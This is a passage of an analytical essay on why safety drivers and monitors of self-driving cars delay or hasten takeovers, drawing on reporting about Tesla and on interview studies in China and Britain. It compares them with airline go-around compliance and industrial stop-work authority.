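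Delaying an intervention to improve the score makes nobody safer, because the software stays the same. Delaying one to record a real failure can give engineers data that helps them prevent the next one, possibly in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, so a company could argue that some extra risk in testing is worth it. But there are safer ways to get much of that data. Electrek reports that Waymo has a team doing similar work on closed courses with dummies. If Tesla did the same, it would miss some unusual cases that occur only on city streets, but it could still test whether the car brakes for cyclists without putting a real one at risk.

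The evidence from Project Rodeo suggests that the main motive was to collect data. A small group of test drivers could hardly change an average taken over Tesla's customers, and the engineers who spoke to Business Insider did not mention the score. But the pressure extended beyond the critical-intervention team. According to Braga, supervisors told drivers they had taken over too soon even when the situation had made them uncomfortable, and drivers in other roles felt they had to keep risky situations going, or create them, to keep their jobs. Those drivers had a reason to wait even if the recording wasn't useful.

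### What labellers learned to leave alone

Labellers influence the car's behaviour before anyone drives it, because the network learns from the examples they approve. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a 2024 Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former labelling staff. Some said Tesla had told them the software should ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red. One former worker thought Tesla wanted it to drive "like a human would, not a robot that's just following the ...".

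There is a reasonable case for letting the car cross lane lines. A car that could never do so would get stuck behind debris, double-parked vans and other obstacles, or stop where other drivers didn't expect it. Shroff had shown Musk a demonstration in which the network crossed lane lines to get around rubbish bins and fallen cones. A sign banning right turns on red is different, since authorities often put one up where drivers can't see crossing traffic or where many people walk. InsideEVs points out that the software had other protections, such as yielding to oncoming traffic and stopping for obstacles. These help only if the car detects the hazard, and poor visibility may be the reason for the sign.

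Labellers also told Business Insider that they had to prioritise flaws that affected Musk or people who posted videos of their hands-free drives. According to Reuters reporting summarised by the Miami Herald, Tesla staff preparing for public robotaxi demonstrations worked long hours mapping particular routes and training the software on the known hazards there. Former employees said Tesla could not realistically do this everywhere.

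Fixing a fault on Musk's commute can help other drivers too, and any company will prepare for a demonstration, but the chief executive may then underestimate how often the car fails elsewhere. Uber's team had tried to make its car smoother for one important ride, which may have affected the car's braking rules. Extra training on a favoured route is safer during the ride itself because it doesn't require the car to brake less. However, an executive who has just had a perfect ride may be more willing to remove the human supervisor.

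In May 2026, Reuters published interviews with nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026) reports that seven of the nine labellers would not ride in a Tesla running FSD. At least five routinely saw clips of cars speeding, which engineers and managers treated as a lower priority than rare problems such as unusual road layouts. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

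Labellers see an unrepresentative sample of driving because they spend much of their job looking through footage for mistakes. Their reluctance to ride is therefore weaker evidence of how often FSD fails than it may seem. Some of the failures were still serious. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) mentions accounts of cars that hit a concrete wall, failed to pull over for emergency vehicles and nearly struck children.

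Their account of priorities is more useful, because they were in a position to know what managers asked them to work on. It also matches what one would expect from a team that optimises miles per intervention. Speeding feels smooth and rarely makes an owner grab the wheel, while a confusing junction produces takeovers that the team can see on the screens. No one has reported Tesla giving this as its reason, and managers may have thought that customers wanted to keep up with traffic. Either way, the effect on safety is considerable. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 35 mph stops in about 15 metres, but a car braking equally hard from 45 mph is still doing 28 mph at that distance.

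On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the evaluation, estimates that 1,000 vehicles are covered and lists no crashes. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to open the investigation the petitioner requested.

### The monitor in the passenger seat

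Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. An employee called a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat, with buttons that could stop the car or make it pull over, as Electrek reported before the launch. The driver's seat was empty, so nobody could steer. Electrek also reported that monitors kept a finger ready on a stop button for the first two months.

The arrangement could work well at low speed. Futurism describes a video from the first days in which a robotaxi was turning into a drop-off spot as a UPS truck backed into the same spot. The car didn't react, and the monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen in time to prevent a collision.

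In other situations, stopping the car was wrong or not enough. One of the launch videos described by Fortune (2025) shows a car entering a lane meant for oncoming traffic and then crossing a double yellow line to get back. Pressing the button then could have left the car stationary in front of oncoming vehicles. Letting it continue may have been the monitor's better choice, although someone at a steering wheel would have had an even better option. On another ride, filmed by the investment firm ARK Invest, the car could not complete a left turn. Electrek (2025) reports that the monitor had to get out in the middle of traffic and walk round to the driver's seat.

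Under the decision rule, a monitor with only a stop button should wait for more certainty than a safety driver should. Stopping in a traffic lane risks a rear-end collision, which increases the harm from a false alarm, F, and it prevents only some of the crashes that steering and braking could prevent. Suppose F is 5 units instead of 1 and stopping removes half of the 999 units of harm from a missed hazard. The threshold becomes 5/(5 + 0.5 × 999), or about 1%, ten times the original 0.1%. Moving an employee from the driver's seat to the passenger seat could therefore delay interventions as much as the company target that made false alarms count tenfold, even if the monitor has no bonus at stake.

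Following Electrek, Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* claims that Tesla left the driver's seat empty for the sake of appearances. This is plausible, since the driver's controls were there and unused, but it is the journalists' inference. Tesla put the safety monitor in the driver's seat for motorway trips, which began on 1 September 2025.

Reporters have described the monitors' buttons in detail, but not Tesla's instructions on when to press them. Futurism mentions a growing list of incidents in which monitors did not intervene. Some may have hesitated, and others may have judged that stopping would make things worse. Project Rodeo shows that Tesla had trained some employees to wait, but there is no evidence that it gave the same instruction to the monitors riding with paying passengers.

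### After the monitors

Tesla started removing monitors on 22 January 2026, but most of its roughly 50 robotaxis still carried one in early April, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* (2026). Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running entirely without monitors by 20 August.

Remote operators can take over some of the monitor's work, but not emergency stops. In a March 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Tesla said its operators could take direct control only as a last resort, once the car was moving at 2 mph or less, and could then drive it at up to 10 mph. They can therefore move a stuck car out of the way, but they can't take control of one heading for a pedestrian at 30 mph. Tesla refused to disclose how often operators take control, calling the figure a trade secret, so the public can't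 calculate miles per intervention for remote operators either.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, tallies crash reports up to the end of September 2026 and lists 19 robotaxi crashes with monitors aboard and 24 without. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes, and in four of those the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control.

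These counts can't show whether the monitors prevented crashes, because the comparison lacks Tesla's mileage with monitors, but they do allow a rough check on the driverless cars. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents" on a 22 July earnings call. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so at least six had happened before the call, and the claim depends heavily on what Tesla counts as "notable".

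Motorhead also argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than mileage, but its figures for the driverless cars suggest the opposite. Those cars had nine crashes in roughly 380,000 miles, or about one per 40,000 miles. In August and September they had 15 more in about 1.6 million miles, or about one per 100,000 miles. Better software or easier routes could explain the improvement, and the crash counts are still small.

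On 3 September Tesla added the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, to the Austin service. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in about two months. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, and the two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in trials with a test driver. The service has also spread to Houston, though *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the advertised area includes downtown locations where the cars won't go.

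When no safety monitor is aboard, a worried passenger has to decide whether to intervene. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes a Stop button, for emergencies only, that requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support staff. A passenger who presses it over a false alarm loses the ride and has to explain the decision to a stranger. Most passengers also have much less practice than a safety driver at telling whether a car will brake late or not at all.

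## What safety drivers in China told researchers

Much of the evidence about pressure on Uber's and Tesla's drivers comes from people who agreed to talk to journalists, some after losing their jobs. Chu, Zong and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), interviewing 26 safety drivers in China. Some worked for companies that wanted them to wait before taking over, and others for companies that wanted them to take over early.

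### How the interviews worked

The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recruited drivers through professional communities, social media, personal contacts and referrals from people they had already interviewed. They sought out women and people from different companies, and stopped when further interviews added little. They interviewed 24 men and two women, who had worked for eight companies between them. Nine had already left the job, so they risked less by criticising it. The researchers paid each participant $30.

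Two of the researchers first watched safety drivers at work. Between March and July 2022, the team then interviewed each driver remotely for about an hour, asking about their background, daily work, view of the technology, how they shared control with the car, and their working conditions. Two or three researchers labelled the passages in each transcript, and the team grouped the labels into themes. This method, called thematic analysis, is good at finding the range of people's experiences but isn't designed to measure how common each one is.

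### Learning where the software fails

New drivers trained for a few weeks to several months, and one said that about half of his group failed the exams. The training focused on operating the car and covered little about how the software worked. Even when it covered a specific weakness, drivers found the knowledge hard to use. One had learned that the radar often missed low objects, but said it was difficult to act on this when an obstacle suddenly appeared. Most drivers learned the software's limits by trial and error, and one needed about a year to get to know the car.

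Software updates then made some of that knowledge obsolete. Engineers gave drivers a rough idea of what had changed, but one driver said they "don't know when the car might have a malfunction". Another driver took a car out after an engineer told him remotely that a fault was fixed, and he nearly hit an obstacle.

Learning this way gives drivers a reason to delay takeovers that is unrelated to pay or targets. A driver can only find out whether the car would brake by itself by letting it get closer to the hazard instead of braking at the first sign of trouble. One driver admitted to doing this occasionally out of curiosity, when the car was behaving strangely and the road was empty. He knew he shouldn't and mentioned that the system might record it, so for him the fear of being caught was a reason to take over sooner.

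### Told to wait or told to act early

Of the 26 drivers, 21 had worked with Level 4 cars. When such a car couldn't handle a situation, it was supposed to put itself in a safe state, for example by pulling over. It did not ask the driver to take control, so the driver had to notice the problem unprompted and decide whether the car could cope.

Many drivers said their company gave them guidance on when to take over. According to Chu and colleagues, companies that cared most about efficient testing and good data were more likely to ask drivers to relax their standards for taking over. One driver said his company wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers", because if you take over immediately "you won't know what its abnormal reaction exactly is". Former Autopilot engineers at Tesla gave the same reason for wanting test drivers to wait.

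Companies that put test safety first asked drivers to take over promptly. A driver at one of them said his manager constantly told the team to do so, saying "you should not tempt the reaction boundaries of the car". The manager argued that waiting put the company's property and the driver's own safety at risk, apparently without mentioning pedestrians.

The drivers said this guidance came from the company or a manager. Engineers sometimes rode along, but none of the quoted drivers describes an engineer telling him during a test to hold off on intervening.

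Most drivers said they followed the guidance when little was at stake and ignored it in an emergency. "In that moment, I am unable to give any thought to the company's requirements," one said. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the software's decision might be right. Chu and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which people facing time-critical decisions in highly automated vehicles tended to accept the system's suggestion.

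This is only partly reassuring, because the driver has to decide that a situation has become an emergency, and someone trained to be less sensitive will probably decide that later. By then there may be too little room to brake. One driver said that some situations develop so quickly that a takeover comes too late to change the outcome. Guidance that applies only to ordinary moments can still cause a crash if it delays the driver's response until the situation is an emergency.

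### Pay, appraisal and blame

Drivers described the pay as stable but modest. One said it was enough to cover his needs, and that the insurance and housing fund made the job much better than driving for the ride-hailing service Didi. Chu and colleagues report no wage figures and mention no bonuses, so their interviews don't show whether any company paid drivers for smooth rides or for avoiding takeovers.

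Companies commonly assessed drivers on mileage, working hours and accident rate, with accidents counting most. The researchers don't list the number of takeovers among the common criteria, although the cars recorded each takeover for engineers to analyse. The researchers also don't say whether only automated miles counted. If so, the mileage criterion could discourage takeovers, though a brief one would reduce a driver's mileage very little.

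The penalties for crashes were much clearer. Eight drivers said their company would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. One described a "zero-tolerance policy", and another said that experienced drivers had to answer for crashes caused by the newcomers they had trained. Drivers were also legally responsible for traffic offences caused by the software. One company compensated them with money but could not restore the licence points they lost. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

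The threat of dismissal after a crash may well have been unfair, but it gave drivers a strong reason to take over early. If it makes a crash twice as bad for the driver, the decision rule's threshold for reacting roughly halves. Chu and colleagues likewise list strict responsibility rules among the factors that push drivers to take control, and lenient rules among those that push them to leave the software in charge. The risk of losing licence points also encourages drivers to take over. Tesla's test drivers described letting cars roll through red lights, and a Chinese driver who did that would have been penalised personally.

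Some companies used a more lenient rule, under which they accepted full responsibility for a collision if the software was driving and nobody had interfered. But this rule penalises a driver who tries to prevent a crash and fails. Suppose the car will crash unless the driver takes over, and the driver gets 1 unit of blame for leaving the software in charge but 5 units for taking over and crashing anyway. Taking over reduces the expected blame only if it has more than an 80% chance of preventing the crash. An early takeover would usually meet that threshold, but one in the last second would not, even though it might still make the impact less severe.

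One driver said that if he took over before a crash, the company might decide that he had helped cause it, and if he didn't, he had failed to do his job. The drivers who discussed this dilemma said they would intervene regardless. "I can't watch the car go into an accident," said one. However, people are unlikely to tell a researcher that they would let a car crash to protect themselves from blame. Another driver, after saying they would intervene, added, "I don't know what the rest of my colleagues think."

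### What happened to drivers' reports

One driver felt satisfied when a problem he had reported was suddenly fixed a few days later. Another had reported a fault several times, but it still occurred whenever the car approached a particular junction. "I feel like they just don't want to pay much attention to me," he said.

Other concerns never reached the engineers. One driver kept his theories about the car's faults to himself until he was certain, because he wasn't an engineer and might be wrong. Another avoided asking her manager about simple problems for fear of looking incompetent. Neither driver described a threat, whereas Uber employees talked about a "hit list." The effect on safety could still be similar, since a suspicion about a fault is most useful before anyone is certain.

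Engineers can have good reasons for not fixing a fault. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testers, engineers and managers at nine companies in six countries, three of them in China. One of the Chinese testers described critical failures that were occasional and hard to reproduce, and a product engineer in China had trouble getting complete logs from cars. Both also said that limited time and resources could affect the amount of testing. If a failure might not happen again for weeks, a recording of it is useful, which helps explain why some companies wanted drivers to let the car continue. But the driver who felt ignored was reporting a fault that happened at the same junction every time, so his company's engineers could have driven there and watched it.

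Song and colleagues also found that companies evaluated their cars on interventions and comfort, among other measures. One engineer described mileage targets for successive stages of a release. The researchers did not examine whether managers passed these targets on to safety drivers, so the study does not link the two groups of interviews.

### What 26 interviews can establish

The takeover guidance is the most valuable finding because one credible account is enough to show that a practice exists. At least one company in China asked drivers to delay takeovers to collect data, and at least one asked for the opposite. Companies therefore choose whether to pressure drivers to wait, and road testing can be done without that pressure. The drivers interviewed saw following the company's wishes as part of doing the job well, and none of them needed a bonus to do so.

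The researchers don't say how many of the 26 drivers, or how many of the eight companies, were on each side. They didn't compare the drivers' accounts with the cars' records. To find out how often takeovers came late, someone would have to use recordings to measure the time between the first visible sign of a hazard and the driver's reaction. Comparing companies that asked drivers to wait with those that didn't could show whether waiting led to more crashes. But the study keeps the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't match the interviews to crash reports.

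The lack of any mention of takeover bonuses is weak evidence that companies don't pay them. If one company in ten paid them, a random sample of eight companies would still include no such company 43% of the time. This sample also wasn't random, since many participants came through personal contacts.

Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of the work may have made drivers less critical. This matters most for drivers' accounts of their own attention. Twenty-four of the 26 said that supervising the car took much more concentration than driving it, and few admitted that their attention faded. Drivers typically spent no more than an hour at a time behind the wheel, and the regular breaks may have helped them stay attentive. But a driver who had been looking at a phone would have had good reason not to mention it.

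### Bus drivers who took over for comfort

British research suggests that an incentive for smooth driving can also lead to more takeovers. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed all six safety operators of an automated minibus in Oxfordshire and the man who trained them. They interviewed the operators twice, once during a five-week service around a business park in early 2023 and again that summer, when the bus ran to a railway station on roads with limits of up to 40 mph.

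The trainer told operators, "if in doubt, take back control". He also said that the project's goal was to keep the bus in automated mode as much as possible, and he encouraged nervous beginners to override it less often. On the first route, three operators reported taking over two to four times per 12-minute circuit. By the summer they trusted the bus more and intervened less often for safety.

Once the operators had learned where the bus tended to brake harshly or swerve, they often took control just before those places when passengers were aboard. One did so near an old power station entrance. Operators also took over in heavy traffic to keep to the timetable and avoid holding up other vehicles. Some of the Chinese drivers took over for a related reason, to hide the car's shortcomings from other road users.

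Uber's engineers had to make the software brake less to get a smoother ride, but the safety driver on an autonomous bus can get one by taking over. This is usually safer, because an alert professional is in control at the difficult moment, but the driver could be wrong that the braking is unnecessary. Taking over also distorts the test results. The number of hard brakes per trip falls without any improvement in the software, and the number of takeovers rises even though nothing dangerous has happened.

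The operators also sometimes waited before taking control. One said that if the bus came out of a junction on the wrong side of the road, he would let it "settle itself" as long as there was no other traffic. Another did not take control immediately when the bus mounted a kerb at a roundabout, because it usually corrected itself. Flower and colleagues state that both services ran without any safety incidents or near misses, so either they did not count mounting the kerb as an incident or nobody had reported it as one. The researchers did not measure reaction times, and all six operators were proud of the project and keen to continue, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers report no bonuses or penalties tied to takeovers.

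### Shuttles, test tracks and remote staff

Drivers don't always wait when told to, even when waiting is safe. Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, observed tests of a collision-warning system on Canadian buses. The tests used pedestrian dummies at a closed facility, at no more than 20 km/h. Operators were told to wait so that the tests could measure how they reacted to the system, but some instinctively braked early. This supports the Chinese drivers' claim that instinct overrides guidance when a collision seems close, although the operators were ordinary bus drivers with no training in letting a vehicle make mistakes.

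The same researchers observed and interviewed attendants on automated shuttles in several US cities and the remote staff who monitored them, but don't say how many people they interviewed. Remote staff often had more than ten windows open at once, and urgent alerts appeared silently in a single browser or application tab, so a worker could fail to intervene because the alert was out of sight. Operators in both countries wanted better ways to give feedback, like the Chinese driver whose reports had no effect.

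Other recent research on these jobs adds little about incentives. *Inside AV safety*, an undated summary by the outsourcing company TaskUs of its own interviews with field operators, lists long waits, poor access to toilets and high-stakes decisions without immediate backup, but omits the number of participants. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a test of a remote-assistance interface with 14 people, 12 of them experienced remote operators. It covers the design of the controls, not how employers judge the people using them.

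Part of the safety driver's job in China has moved to an office. KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* profiles a remote assistant at the robotaxi company Pony.ai who spent several hours handling cars that their emergency systems had pulled over. She checked that each car had stopped safely and called the passengers still inside. Like Tesla's remote operators, she can't make an emergency stop if the software fails to brake.

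## When stopping is allowed but rarely done: airline go-arounds and stop-work authority

A company that wants its drivers to intervene early could make that a rule. Airlines have long had such a rule for landings, and many industrial companies give every worker the right to halt an unsafe job. Studies of both suggest that permission to interrupt work has much less effect than hoped.

### When a landing has to be abandoned

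In a go-around, pilots abandon a landing, add power and climb away, usually to try again. Airlines require one when the approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft isn't properly set up to land. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, reproduce the foundation's criteria from 2000. An approach is stable only if:

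- the aircraft is on the correct path and needs only small corrections
- its speed is no lower than the reference landing speed and no more than 20 knots above it
- the wheels and flaps are set for landing
- it is descending no faster than 1,000 feet per minute
- engine power is appropriate
- the crew has finished its briefings and checklists.

The aircraft has to meet these conditions by 1,000 feet above the airport when the pilots are flying on instruments, or by 500 feet in clear weather. If it becomes unstable below that height, the crew must go around immediately. They can still go around until they deploy reverse thrust on the runway.

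Airline crews rarely follow the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those and land in the rest.

Several studies have produced similar figures, but the figures depend on what counts as unstable. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft breaks one criterion, while a US government data programme counts an approach as unstable only if it breaks more than two. Many airlines ignore approaches that break only one criterion when they monitor flights, so pilots can reasonably conclude that nobody minds. Organisations that track compliance told the project off the record that the rate was usually 3 to 5%, but a couple of airlines said theirs was close to 100%.

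Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all airline accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of those that a go-around could have prevented (83%). But their summary takes the 83% from a study of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, and excursions make up only a third of accidents. If the 83% applies only to excursions, the estimate falls to about 27%. Also, about half of landing excursions follow an approach that was stable until the landing itself, so obeying the rule to go around if unstable at 500 feet would not prevent them. Even so, few other crew decisions could prevent so many accidents.

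### Why pilots land anyway

For the same project, the consultancy Presage Group surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world. Each described their most recent go-around or landing from an unstable approach. Pilots who had done both in the past five years were randomly assigned to describe one or the other.

Pilots randomly assigned to describe a go-around rated the risk of the instability at 4.2 on a six-point scale, while those assigned to describe a landing rated it at 2.4. Conditions were better for the landings. The runway was contaminated, for example with water or ice, in 6% of them, compared with 12% of the go-arounds, and wind shear was also less common. So pilots paid attention to danger, but they used their own threshold rather than the company's. Elsewhere in the survey, they said they could correct excess speed or a fast descent until about 500 feet.

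Hindsight probably exaggerates the difference, because most of the landings went well and an approach that ended in a normal landing is easy to remember as safe. The researchers randomised which event pilots recalled, not whether they landed or went around. The groups also differed in ways that chance is unlikely to explain. Pilots describing a landing made up 36% of the whole sample and those describing a go-around 16%, and 11% of the landing group but only 2% of the go-around group flew from South America.

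Few pilots blamed pressure from the company. On a four-point scale of influence, pilots who landed rated company pressure at 1.25, commercial pressure (such as passengers' connections) at 1.60, peer pressure at 1.81 and their own experience at 2.68. Pilots who went around rated company pressure almost the same. Those who landed may have preferred to credit their experience rather than admit they gave in to pressure, but the survey was anonymous, so they had less reason to hide it.

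Fear of punishment doesn't explain the landings either. Only 3 to 7% of pilots, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded people for going around. Pilots who had landed rated the support they would have expected for a go-around at 4.95 out of 6.

Blajev and Curtis's survey data barely supports their suggestion that pilots who land from unstable approaches are less likely to expect a reprimand. Among pilots who had only landed from unstable approaches, 43% said that their company reprimanded pilots for doing so, compared with 46% of those who had only gone around. The difference was not statistically significant.

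Where pilots worked seems to have mattered more. Based on the published percentages, in the past five years roughly two-thirds of the pilots based in South America had only gone around, compared with 27% of the whole sample. Perhaps airlines there enforce the rule more strictly, or one unusually strict airline encouraged its pilots to take part. Either explanation would fit the nearly full compliance that a couple of airlines reported. Unfortunately, the project did not investigate this. Airlines could learn more from those that have solved the problem than from another survey of those that haven't.

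Pilots who went around were also more likely to recall someone prompting the crew to do so (56%, compared with 13% of those who landed). Blajev and Curtis write that in most crews that landed, nobody decided to continue and "it just happened". That is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which 59% of the randomly assigned pilots who described a landing said they had personally decided to continue. But landing is clearly the default, since the aircraft lands if nobody speaks, just as a self-driving car carries on if the safety driver does nothing.

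Many pilots regretted landing. Those who had landed rated the statement that they should not have made that decision at 4.15 out of 6, compared with 1.43 for those who had gone around. Forty-three percent said the experience had changed their views on go-arounds. Yet the industry's compliance rate has hardly changed in years, so either these pilots go back to their old habits or there are too few of them to affect the rate.

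### What managers knew

The Presage Group also surveyed airline managers. Of 880 people who visited the survey site, 164 completed the questionnaire, and the analysis used responses from 128 who set go-around policy or checked the quality of flight operations. Managers who cared about the subject were probably more likely to respond, so the results may make the industry look better than it is.

Only 32% of the managers said they knew how often crews across the industry complied, and those who gave a figure put it at 20% on average, nearly seven times the actual rate. Almost all the airlines had a programme for analysing flight data, but fewer than half of the managers at those airlines could report a compliance rate from it. The rates they reported for their own airlines were even higher than the industry estimates, averaging 44%. Some of these rates could be right, since some airlines claimed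 nearly full compliance, but it's unlikely that so many of the managers worked for exceptional airlines.

Managers who reported rates below 10% were more worried about the problem. A separate analysis found that the managers who saw the most risk were more likely to have jobs where they could only make recommendations, and they felt less comfortable raising the issue with senior management.

Most of the airline managers didn't know how often pilots landed from unstable approaches, although their companies had recorded the data. There is no sign that they wanted pilots to do this. At Uber and Tesla, by contrast, the evidence suggests that managers wanted more miles or later takeovers.

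### Would a no-blame policy help?

Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines adopt no-fault policies, under which pilots face no blame for going around, but they don't test whether such policies change what pilots do. Their survey suggests that the effect would be small, since hardly any pilots reported reprimands for go-arounds. However, reprimands may be rare because of existing policies, and compliance might be even worse without them. Finding out would require comparing airlines before and after they adopted a policy.

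They think automatic warnings of an unstable approach could be the single most effective measure. Because the warning is factual, a junior pilot doesn't have to challenge a captain's judgement. They also want the monitoring pilot to call out at fixed heights on every approach, for example "500, stabilized" or "500, not stabilized". If pilots speak only when something is wrong, silence could mean that the approach is fine, that nobody noticed a problem, or that someone was afraid to mention it.

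Another recommendation is for airlines to set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Such a target at least encourages interruptions, unlike Tesla's score for miles without one. But an airline could meet it by changing the definition of an unstable approach. The foundation's proposed guidelines from 2017 would loosen part of the definition, by requiring full stability at 500 feet where the old rule required it at 1,000 feet on instruments, and tighten another part, by cutting the allowed excess speed from 20 knots to 10. They were meant to give pilots a rule they believed in, which is sensible, but a higher compliance rate under them would not by itself mean that pilots had become more willing to go around.

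### When going around is the greater risk

A go-around can be dangerous too. It requires a sudden change of plan close to the ground, and most airline pilots get little practice at it. A short-haul pilot does one or two a year on average, and a long-haul pilot does one every two or three years. About one in ten reported go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel. Recorded flight data shows one such problem, flying too fast for the flap setting, in about 2 to 3% of go-arounds.

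Full compliance with the policy of going around from unstable approaches would make go-arounds far more common. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around on about 290 of every 100,000 approaches. If the crews who now land from unstable approaches (3,880 per 100,000) also went around, the total would rise to about 4,170, more than fourteen times as many. If one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, that would add nearly 390 such outcomes per 100,000 approaches. Most of the extra go-arounds would do no harm, and pilots would get more practice, but controllers would have to fit thousands of unexpected climbing aircraft around departing traffic.

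Some landings that break the rules are clearly safer than a go-around. Blajev and Curtis give the example of an aircraft that needs 3,500 feet to land on a 12,000-foot runway. Company policy might require a go-around if the wheels have not touched down within the first 3,000 feet. Pilots who have agreed beforehand to accept a touchdown at 4,000 feet would still have more than twice the distance they need.

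In the decision rule, the danger of a go-around increases F, the harm from a false alarm, so pilots should want more certainty before they interrupt a landing. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that nobody has established when an unstable approach becomes riskier than going around. Without that threshold, we can't say that the 97% of crews who land anyway are all reckless. Some are certainly wrong to land, because the group includes crews on the most dangerous approaches.

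Delaying a go-around can also make it more dangerous. The project reviewed 64 accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2012 that involved a go-around. The crew had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases (about seven of 18) but only 8% of the moderate-risk ones (about two of 25). This is weak evidence because the numbers are small, the researchers did not choose the sample at random, and delays were somewhat more common in the no-risk cases than in the moderate-risk ones. Still, it makes sense that a go-around is harder when the pilot has less height and a more complicated situation to handle. Taking over late in a car has a similar disadvantage.

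### The right to stop work

Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job that seems unsafe. It is common in hazardous industries, and companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to use it. If there is an accident, the company can use the pledge to blame a worker who didn't stop the job, even though the policy was meant to protect workers.

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in various jobs in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping an unsafe task depended on the worker's willingness and also on the procedures, equipment and people around the worker, which needed to support the formal authority to stop.

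Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, summarise what those workers said discouraged them from stopping work. Some feared how others would respond or doubted that anyone would believe them. Others disagreed with colleagues about how dangerous the job was. Experience and job security also influenced their decisions. The formal policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping, and general support from managers and teammates helped too.

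Trade publications describe similar obstacles. SHRM, a US association for human-resources professionals, quotes a practitioner who mentions being new to a crew, intimidation and pressure from colleagues. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation.

### A workplace where crews stopped all the time

When Havinga and colleagues watched people work, however, they found that crews often stopped. One of them spent three months at a water utility and went out with six maintenance crews, ten operators in all, as they repaired burst mains, leaks and valves. Crews stopped work on more than half of the days he observed. Operators working alone handed over at least part of nearly half their jobs to another crew, sometimes after only looking at the site.

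The crews stopped because another crew had better tools or more people, because the job would outlast their shift, or because it would cut off customers' water around dinner time. They didn't think of stopping as a safety measure. They learned when to hand over a job as part of learning to do the work well. A crew told the dispatchers what the job needed and did not have to justify its decision.

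Written rules had little direct effect on whether crews stopped work. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead a crew to stop only once, on a job inside a rail corridor where the crew needed a railway observer. Even then, the operator knew the rule and didn't open the checklist. All but one of the crews said at least one item on the checklists they had completed that day was impossible to follow. They carried on because the next crew would have had the same problem, so stopping would have delayed the job without making it safer. The rail job was different because the dispatchers could arrange an observer.

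Crews kept working when a job was urgent and no replacement crew was available. They were also reluctant to leave customers without water or to leave a hole open in the road. At the most remote depot, crews often heard what had happened to the jobs they had handed over, and they talked more about the burden on their colleagues. This was a kind of production pressure, but it came from concern for customers and colleagues, and no bonus was involved.

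These findings don't refute the focus groups, because Havinga and colleagues used a very broad definition. They counted every case in which a crew considered leaving, or decided to leave, a job unfinished at the planned time, and most of their cases were as much about convenience as safety. In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, Havinga accepted that many stop-work decisions are difficult. His host, David Provan, who worked on the focus-group study, gave the example of a pilot who refuses to take off with 300 passengers aboard. Provan also said that the focus groups had relied on workers' accounts and that his team had never watched anyone decide to stop. People asked about stopping work for safety probably recall dramatic cases rather than routine ones.

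The utility's practice still suggests a better approach than a signed pledge. Havinga argued in the podcast that companies could avoid many of the hard decisions by organising work so that crews choose how to finish a job rather than whether to stop. This requires giving crews somewhere to send the jobs they stop.

Training people to speak up is the more common approach, and its record is mixed. Havinga and colleagues cite research in which assertiveness training made people more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises. But they report that crew resource management, the wider aviation training programme that includes assertiveness training, has not been shown to reduce accidents.

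The psychologist Dov Zohar developed the idea of safety climate, which is workers' shared sense of what their employer rewards, whatever its policies say. It helps explain why a formal right to stop can have such different effects. One operator at the utility dismissed the company's "zero harm" slogan as a motto but said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished. Airline pilots also expected support for going around, but they had seen many unstable landings pass without comment, which could teach them that landing was normal even though going around was allowed.

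### How much this applies to safety drivers

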